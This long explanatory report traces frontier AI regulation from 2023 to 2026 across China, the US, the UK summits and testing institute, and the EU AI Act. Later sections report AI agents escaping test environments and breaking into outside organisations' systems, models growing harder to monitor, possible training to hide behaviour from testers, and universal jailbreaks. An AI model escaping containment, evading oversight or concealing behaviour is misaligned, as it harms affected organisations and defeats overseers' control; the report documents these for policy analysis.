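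The Chinese government wanted an AI industry as well as control over its output. The final measures encourage work on chips, algorithms and shared training data, and they are milder than the draft. AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) requires generated content to be accurate, which no developer could guarantee. In the final version, providers are to take effective steps to improve accuracy. Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies, opened its chatbot Ernie to the general public on 31 August, about two weeks after the measures took effect.

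The most important provision for frontier risk is the exemption in Article 2, which excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could train a very capable model and use it internally without any duty under these measures, even if the model could find weaknesses in other people's computer systems. The measures would still cover a small public chatbot with no such ability. They contain no compute threshold and do not require tests for dangerous capabilities. China had binding rules on generative AI before the EU or the United States, but those rules gave its regulators little control over the most dangerous models a company might build.

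### The Senate hearing and the voluntary commitments

The US Congress had more legal power than any of these regulators, because it could pass new laws. On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee on technology and privacy questioned Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and read by software that had cloned his voice from his speeches.

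Altman asked for regulation, which surprised several senators. He proposed a new agency that would license the development of models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw a company's licence if it broke safety standards. For example, he suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent auditors would check compliance. He wanted to exempt smaller companies and open-source projects whose models fell below the threshold.

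Montgomery argued instead that the government should regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones. She did not think a new agency was necessary. Marcus supported one and compared it to the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before companies can sell them. Outside the hearing, critics suspected that licensing would protect OpenAI from new competitors.

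An agency like the one Altman proposed would have needed a statute, staff able to judge the tests, and some agreement on where the threshold should lie. The senators had none of these in May 2023, so the hearing informed them but did not change any company's obligations.

The White House got quicker results by asking companies for voluntary commitments, which President Biden announced on 21 July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to have internal and external testers check new models for biological, cyber and other dangers before release. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, share information about risks with governments and each other, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish their models' limitations.

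These promises addressed frontier risk more directly than Italy's conditions or China's measures. Those about particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and others already on the market. But the companies accepted no deadlines or penalties, and they could decide for themselves how much testing was enough. Several were already doing some of what they promised. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might have been able to treat a broken promise as deceptive conduct, but it would first have had to show what the vague wording required.

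### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023, two days before the UK opened its AI Safety Summit. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It can bind a private company only if Congress has already given the president the necessary power.

Biden used the Defense Production Act to impose the duties on AI developers. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry towards military needs. It also lets the government demand information from companies about industrial capacity. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as large general models that could, for example, help non-experts make biological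 weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

The companies had to report:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it from interference
- who held the model's weights and how they protected them from theft
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to reduce the risks

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to disclose its location and total power.

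Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Biological models are usually much smaller than language models, so the higher threshold would have missed them. Ten thousand A100 chips running at their rated speed would reach the lower threshold in about nine hours. A computing cluster had to be reported if it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 in under twelve days.

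Outside researchers estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the order's general threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. Because it also covered planned training, the government could learn about such a model before it existed. No other response in 2023 gave officials such advance notice by law.

### Tasks for agencies and the need for Congress

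The rest of the order mostly instructed agencies to do things, many with deadlines of 90 to 270 days. NIST had to write guidance on red-team testing, and the Energy Department had to build tools for detecting nuclear, chemical and biological dangers. The Department of Homeland Security had to assess how AI might help people make weapons of these kinds. Agencies that funded biological research had to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a screening framework. Other provisions were meant to promote AI, such as faster visas for AI experts.

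Biden also used a separate law on economic emergencies to direct the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented computers to train large models. The proposal had to go through public comment before it could bind anyone.

The wording of Biden's order reflected the limits of his authority. The Energy Department had to carry out its plan only as far as existing law and available money allowed. The order only "encouraged" independent regulators, whose leaders do not take orders from the president in the usual way, to consider rules for critical infrastructure. Without Congress, Biden could not create a licensing agency, set new penalties or appropriate money for enforcement. The reporting duty did not let officials block a model either, so a company could report alarming test results and still release the model.

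Some Republicans argued that Biden had stretched a law meant for wartime production to regulate ordinary commercial software. His administration answered that dangerous AI models mattered to national defence and that the government was only asking for information. No court decided the question. The Commerce Department began requiring reports in early 2024 and in September proposed a permanent system of quarterly reporting, but it had not completed the rule when Biden left office.

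Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back as president and 448 days after Biden issued it. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* traces the revocation to one line of Executive Order 14148, which cancelled many of Biden's orders. Three days later, Trump told officials to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Trump could cancel the order without a vote in Congress because Biden had issued it without one. A statute would probably have taken longer to pass, but it would have been harder to remove.

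### Existing powers made quick action possible

The Garante, the Chinese regulators and Biden all acted within a year because they already had legal powers they could apply to AI companies. Altman's proposed licensing agency had the support of the best-known company in the field, but no existing law authorized it. Ignorance of the technology cannot explain this difference, since the senators had tried ChatGPT too. These cases suggest that governments can respond within months when they only have to interpret an existing law, but take longer when they need to pass a new one.

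Even when an authority had the power to act, an official still had to decide that the problem was urgent and that existing law could be applied to it. OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU until February 2024, so until then every national privacy authority could have acted against it under the same GDPR provisions as Italy, but none of the others blocked ChatGPT. Spain opened an investigation on 13 April 2023, and the European authorities set up a joint task force the same day. Biden could have used the Defense Production Act throughout 2023 but tried voluntary commitments first.

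Existing powers also determined which risks governments dealt with first. Italy had a privacy law, so its privacy authority asked about personal data. China had an extensive system for controlling online information, and its regulators extended it to chatbots. Neither government had a comparable law about the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models. The American reporting duty came closest to addressing those capabilities, but it took effect well after the Italian and Chinese measures. It gave the government information about frontier models but no authority to stop one.

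## November 2023 onward: the UK AI Safety Summit and its successors

On 1 November 2023, representatives of 28 countries met at Bletchley Park in England for the first global summit on the risks of frontier AI. The host, British prime minister Rishi Sunak, kept to the decision his government had made seven months earlier not to make rules for these models. Instead, his government hired researchers to test the models and persuaded AI companies to give them access.

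### The white paper of March 2023

On 29 March 2023 the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper setting out its plans. Ministers kept the policy of leaving AI to each sector's existing regulators. They gave them five principles, including safety and fairness, but no new powers and, at first, no legal duty to apply the principles.

ChatGPT was four months old by then, and ministers did consider the models behind it. Ritchie and colleagues quote their conclusion that it "would be premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, since a rule might stifle innovation and slow AI adoption. Tim Clement-Jones, who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, called the plan "toothless exhortation" and objected that nobody would oversee AI development where no regulator existed.

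The money came a month later, on 24 April, when Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce. At first, ministers intended it mainly to promote AI, though they also wanted Britain to set an example on AI safety. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, they planned to spend it on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. They modelled the taskforce on the group that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Outside experts would work alongside officials, report directly to the prime minister and make decisions quickly.

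### How the taskforce turned to safety

The taskforce's purpose changed within two months. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits*, a Reuters report, lists the risks they discussed, from disinformation to existential threats. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from AI's economic opportunities to its dangers, and that each agreed to let British officials test new models before release. Ritchie and colleagues add that the three executives argued for Britain to lead an international summit, so the companies had encouraged a meeting where governments would discuss how to oversee them.

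Sunak announced the summit in June. On 18 June he appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the Foundation Model Taskforce. Hogarth had signed the open letter calling for a pause in training and had warned in print against a race to build machines with general human abilities. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* lists safety research as a key focus for the months before the summit. Hogarth agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models.

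The same announcement included the companies' promise of "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had settled what that meant. According to TIME, British officials first asked for the weights, which would have let them examine a model from the inside. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property because they feared theft and expected other governments to make the same demand. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could do most of their tests by typing questions to the model, and they privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

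If the tests ran on a company's own computers, its staff could watch them and train the model to hide the behaviour that the testers were looking for. The companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to enter classified information. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said testers could work around this limit by asking for detailed laboratory advice about a harmless virus, because a model that could give such advice could do the same for a dangerous one.

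Irving had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and other researchers came from the same companies. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute that grew out of the taskforce, told CEPA, a policy research centre, that it succeeded because it had early political support, freedom to operate, money and talented staff. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark also praised its speed. Ritchie and colleagues quote him as saying he would have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong". Clark had an interest in praising the institute because it had no power over his company, but researchers would probably not have left leading laboratories for a body that could not do serious work.

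### Sunak's case for testing before legislating

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given on 26 October, Sunak (2023) said that only the developers were testing their models for safety, that competition gave them a reason to hurry, and that even they did not always understand what a model might become able to do. He wanted the state to check their work, but he refused to "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something people did not yet fully understand.

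Sunak faced the Collingridge dilemma, and building a testing body was a reasonable response because officials who run their own tests learn what a rule would need to cover. But he also described his presumption in favour of innovation as a point of principle. Better knowledge would not remove that objection to regulation, so the tests were never certain to lead to a law.

In the same speech he announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute. It took over the taskforce's staff and work.

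### The Bletchley Declaration

About 150 people attended the summit on 1 and 2 November. The heads of the leading AI companies came, as did Giorgia Meloni, the prime minister of Italy, Kamala Harris, the vice president of the United States, and Ursula von der Leyen, who led the European Commission. China sent its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui. Some Conservatives had opposed inviting China, but Sunak replied that no serious strategy could leave out one of the leading AI powers.

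The 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Two weeks earlier, Sunak had been pressing other governments to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). He largely succeeded, as the signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and gave developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

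The declaration did not oblige anyone to act on the danger it described. It has no compute threshold, required test or penalty. Signatories "encourage" developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities, and they promise risk-based policies that may differ by country. They also recommend considering a "pro-innovation" approach, a phrase from the British white paper. The text does not cover military AI or the publication of model weights. Even so, it was the first time the United States and China had endorsed the same description of the danger.

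### Testing, a scientific report and two institutes

On the second day a smaller group agreed to cooperate on testing models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China is not on the list, but Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, counts it among the signatories of a commitment on testing. Cuéllar called the result a major diplomatic achievement. He was at the time head of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute that had advised the British government on the summit.

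The testing agreement was looser than his account implies. Depending on their circumstances, governments would "plan" to invest in testing and to share results where it was safe. The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models, but nobody specified what should happen if a model failed.

Some participants wanted more. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records several proposals that they put off to later summits:

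- turning voluntary commitments into law
- presuming that a model is dangerous until its developer has shown otherwise, at least above a certain level of capability
- letting governments test models early in training
- setting limits on how often a system may fail or behave unexpectedly

All the countries supported a common scientific assessment. Sunak had proposed it on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports summarise research for governments. He announced in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023) that Yoshua Bengio would chair the first assessment, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The countries nominated experts to advise Bengio's writing team, and the British institute provided its administrative staff. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025.

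The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute during the summit and placed it within NIST. TIME put the British institute's budget at about ten times the American one's. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and exchange staff, according to the British institute's list of announcements.

### Objections to the summit

More than 100 organisations had criticised the summit before it began. Signatories of their open letter, which Cantwell-Corn (2023) presented in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, included British and American trade union federations, Amnesty International and Mozilla. They complained that workers and affected communities had little part in a closed meeting, while the companies that built frontier models were helping to shape the rules. They also thought the agenda focused on remote "existential risks" when algorithms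 were already getting people fired or unfairly profiled for loans.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, said the small venue limited it to 100 guests, according to Verdict. The limit does not explain why those guests were chosen. The government told Parliament that it had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders before the summit.

The organisers responded to criticism of the agenda by saying that governments could deal with frontier risks and present harms at the same time. The new institute's initial remit partly supported this, since it covered risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of human control. But the summit produced no comparable plan for protecting workers from automated decisions, and delegates focused mostly on frontier models.

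Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, objected to the lack of binding duties and called Sunak an "inaction man". He argued that if AI posed dangers as grave as Sunak had described, the government should place requirements on the companies building it. Eight months later Kyle became technology secretary and was responsible for deciding whether to impose them.

In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, the Institute for Government, a London think tank, judged the summit a diplomatic success despite its limited results, but noted that much domestic work remained. In February 2024 ministers conceded that every country would eventually want mandatory measures for the most capable models, but maintained that Britain did not need them yet.

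### The Seoul promises

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France. The framework would define the point at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would keep them below it. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that point.

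These promises went further than the ones companies made to the White House in 2023, because they included a deadline and a condition for stopping. But each company set its own thresholds and decided whether it had crossed them.

By the Paris summit in February 2025, about ten of the sixteen companies had published a framework. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI were among those that had not. Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft, missed its own May deadline for the final version and completed it in August. That month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March before publishing full safety information. Google denied this. Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published a document, but it was much harder for them to tell whether the company followed it.

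Governments had a mixed record too. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reports that 28 partners agreed in Seoul that, without safeguards, frontier models should not have certain capabilities, such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons or evading human oversight. They still had not agreed on any specific thresholds by the Paris summit. They did keep their promise to link their testing bodies. Ten institutes or equivalent offices formed an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

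China signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul Declaration. Ritchie and colleagues note that it later signed the Paris statement.

### From safety to investment in Paris

France named its summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron put jobs, culture, the environment and public benefit on the agenda alongside safety, and he and the European Commission announced large investments in AI infrastructure there. Bengio's first full report had come out less than two weeks earlier, but the delegates did not base their negotiations on it.

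JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit he had come to talk about opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and criticised European rules on technology companies.

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Its stated objection was that the statement did too little about serious risks, whereas Vance had attacked regulation itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity to address the dangers of advanced AI. Union and civil society groups had also called the Bletchley summit a missed opportunity, but for nearly the opposite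 reason.

India hosted the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Influence's *February AI policy update* (2026) describes how the agenda broadened further. The hosts emphasised development and wider access to AI. Many more countries stood to gain from discussing these subjects than from discussing models that only a few companies could build. The participants at Bletchley had expected later summits to take up their stricter proposals for frontier models, but none of the three that followed produced a binding international rule.

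### The institutes under new names

Three days after the Paris summit, Kyle renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. This removed part of the government's earlier answer to its critics. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. Both bodies continued to test models.

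The British institute's technical record is good. By November 2024 it had evaluated 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Google released Gemini Ultra in February 2024, so within ten months of receiving their first funding, British officials had tested a leading model before the public could use it. CEPA's 2026 article puts the total at more than 30 models and credits the institute with finding over a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, all of which OpenAI fixed before release. The article's author held a fellowship supported by Google, whose models the institute tests.

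The tests also gave governments evidence about the pace of change. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from the British technology department (DSIT), summarises two years of results to December 2025. Models completed under 9 percent of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025. The institute's testers also look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, but they still got past the protections of every system they tested.

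Irving told TIME that the science of testing was not strong enough to rule out all risks, so the institute can report a danger it finds but cannot certify that a model is safe. It often withholds its results for security or commercial reasons, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company acted on them. It also cannot order a company to delay or withdraw a model. Irving acknowledged that in a purely voluntary system, it was hard to avoid having to stay on good terms with the companies.

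### The promised British law

Before winning the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to change that system by introducing binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the plan in its first King's Speech, which lists the laws it intends to pass, but did not commit to a particular bill. It also planned to give the institute a statutory basis. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing American investment if they acted too soon.

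In September 2025 City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported that the government had not even published a consultation. In December Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, all but confirmed that she would not bring forward an AI bill (Influence, *December AI policy update*, 2025). In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give Parliament a timetable (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By July a minister in the Lords was instead promoting a bill to make regulation more favourable to growth (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

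The government did not revive the plan after Andy Burnham became prime minister. Its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier models, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* also found no progress. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and Parliament's human rights committee was calling for legislation. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own bill to ban superintelligent AI. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower measures against national security threats.

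### Capacity without legal power

Sunak's government went from the first £100 million to a permanent testing institute in about six months. Britain still had no law on the most powerful models more than two years after Labour promised one. This suggests that a government can learn about a technology quickly even when legislation is slow. A prime minister can fund a team, hire experts and negotiate with companies without asking Parliament for new powers. Britain also had a recent precedent in its vaccine taskforce and a leading AI company in London, advantages that many governments lacked.

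The same arrangement may have made legislation seem less urgent. In August 2026 Narayan said that Britain could regulate if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. While the companies cooperated, ministers could cite this as a reason to wait.

Access soon became less certain. In September 2026 news reports claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that on 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never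 confirmed that Britain had lost access more widely, although Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states as fact that the United States had blocked access.

Narayan also promised to examine stronger legal protections and the reporting of serious AI incidents. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected that his plans contained no new regulatory powers, no timetable and no obligations on developers. A British statute could make testing a condition of offering a model in the UK, but it could not compel an American company to share a model offered only in the United States. To test such models, the government's testing institute would still need the consent of the company and the US government.

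## 2021 to 2026: the European Union rewrites its AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission could not fine developers of frontier models until 2 August 2026, and had fined none by early December. In the meantime, legislators changed much of what the law covered.

### A law built around intended use

The Commission sorted AI systems by the use their makers intended. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as public authorities scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and to allow high-risk uses under strict conditions. People would have to be told when they were talking to a chatbot, deepfakes would need a label, and most other AI systems would face no new requirements.

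Annex III of the proposal listed high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education and law enforcement. One entry covered software that estimates whether a person will reoffend. The maker of a high-risk system had to manage its risks, meet data quality standards and assess its own compliance before selling the system. As Verfassungsblog points out, the law presumed that anything outside the defined categories was low-risk.

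The proposal defined a system's "intended purpose" as the use its maker specified in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that sold a program for ranking job applicants had stated a purpose on the list of high-risk uses. OpenAI offered GPT-3 for almost any task involving text, so the proposal gave the company no high-risk duties, however capable the model became.

### Council drafts before ChatGPT

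The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states meet, both had to approve the law. Officials in the Council noticed the gap within months. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, circulated a draft with a new article on general-purpose AI. The article confirmed that offering a general-purpose system would not by itself bring a company under the Act. Anyone who gave the system a high-risk purpose would take on the duties.

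After taking over the chair, France reversed this approach in May 2022. It proposed that developers should meet some of the high-risk requirements if customers might use their systems in high-risk ways. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch and too soon to take account of it. Ministers kept the French idea but weakened it. The requirements would apply only after the Commission had decided how to adapt them, and a developer could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

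The EU had drafted rules for general-purpose AI before most people had tried it. But ministers still treated a general-purpose system as a possible part of a risky product. Their text did not require developers to check whether a model could write malicious software or help someone make a weapon, because neither was on the list of high-risk uses.

### Parliament's rules and the three-country paper

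Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. By then ChatGPT had been public for six months, and members had added separate duties for foundation models that applied whatever the customer used them for. Developers would have to register their models in an EU database, involve independent experts in evaluating them, and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Companies offering generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Parliament set no compute threshold, so a start-up's small model would have faced the same duties as GPT-4.

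In November 2023, while the institutions were negotiating a joint text, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risks lay in the applications of AI and not in the technology itself, the same reasoning used in the 2021 proposal. They suggested "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's abilities and limits, and would face no penalties at first. Two AI start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for lighter rules.

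The three governments needed only one ally to block a law in the Council. Any four member states with more than 35 percent of the EU's population can do so, and these three countries have about 47 percent.

Negotiators reached a political agreement late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. The agreement included the binding duties for models that Parliament wanted, but it narrowed their scope, as the three governments wanted, by applying the heaviest duties only to the most capable models. Companies could follow a code of practice to show that they complied. Unlike the codes in the three-country paper, this one is backed by a statute, so a company that refuses to sign still has to obey the law.

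### Two levels of duty

The final Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to:

- keep technical documentation that regulators can request
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Developers who release a model under an open licence can skip some of the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that this exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

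Developers of models with systemic risk must also test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and then assess and reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and cyberattack. The Commission's list of large-scale harms includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A developer that breaks the rules on general-purpose models risks a fine of 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

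A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold without a new statute. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Commission on these classifications and can alert it to a dangerous model.

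Outside estimates put GPT-4 above the European threshold, so the Act covered a model already in wide use, whereas President Biden's order was aimed at later models.

### The calendar and the code of practice

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages over several years. The dates below include the changes made in 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited uses |
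| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Most rules for high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

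The code of practice was due by 2 May 2025. Independent experts finished drafting it on 10 July, leaving companies 23 days before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of the most advanced models. These developers write down which risks they will accept, test each model against those limits and report the results to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

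For the following year, the duties were law, but the Commission could not punish companies for ignoring them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the EU, describes supervision in this period as very cooperative. Agence Europe reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said access to models and requests for information would become mandatory only in August 2026. The EU's rules on frontier models therefore became fully binding five years and three months after the original proposal.

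### What the Omnibus postponed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. Companies were due to comply with most high-risk rules in August 2026, but European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that explained how. According to a New York Times report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, implementation was also slowed by changing priorities and fears that regulation would weaken Europe against the United States and China.

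The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline they were meant to move. They postponed most high-risk rules by 16 months, to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they postponed the rules by a year, to August 2028.

The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models, the compute threshold or the August 2026 enforcement date. The rules the Commission designed in 2021 will therefore apply more than two years after the rules for general-purpose models, which it had left out of that design.

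The EU also added one rule quickly in the same package. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating the social network X over sexualised images that people had made with its AI tool Grok. By 2 December a ban on AI systems for such images applied across the EU, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Unlike rules about what a future model might be able to do, this ban addressed a harm that already had identifiable victims and covered a use that lawmakers could define in a sentence.

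### The first information requests

The AI Office used its new powers within about three weeks. On 24 August 2026 it began sending formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Many of the requests concerned copyright. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, these went to companies that had not published summaries of their training content or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

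Officials also asked developers of the most advanced models how they secured their models, whether outside experts tested them and how they monitored them after release. These questions were pressing because in July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins at three organisations.

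The Act already required companies to report serious incidents, but the AI Office did not hear about all of them. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an incident in May. OpenAI's models had left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Virkkunen later said that officials had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

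Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that by October the Commission's AI Office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic supplied voluntarily insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests. On 6 November the Commission sent them more questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

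In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

A shortage of staff may limit enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The whole AI Office employed about 125, and it also had to oversee other parts of the Act. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaign groups and researchers objected that the strictest duties rested on the companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results for itself. Access to models was also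 uncertain. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the US government restricted its export, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

### Models that escape before release

A formal case would have to settle whether the Act covers a model that its developer has not yet put on sale. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that legislators designed the law like product legislation, around the moment when a company places a product on the market. An agent that attacks a real company during an internal test does not fit that design well.

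The Commission reads the law more broadly. It maintains that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired, and that it can act during testing if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Article 55 partly supports this reading, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from development as well as from sale and use. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that officials could treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment.

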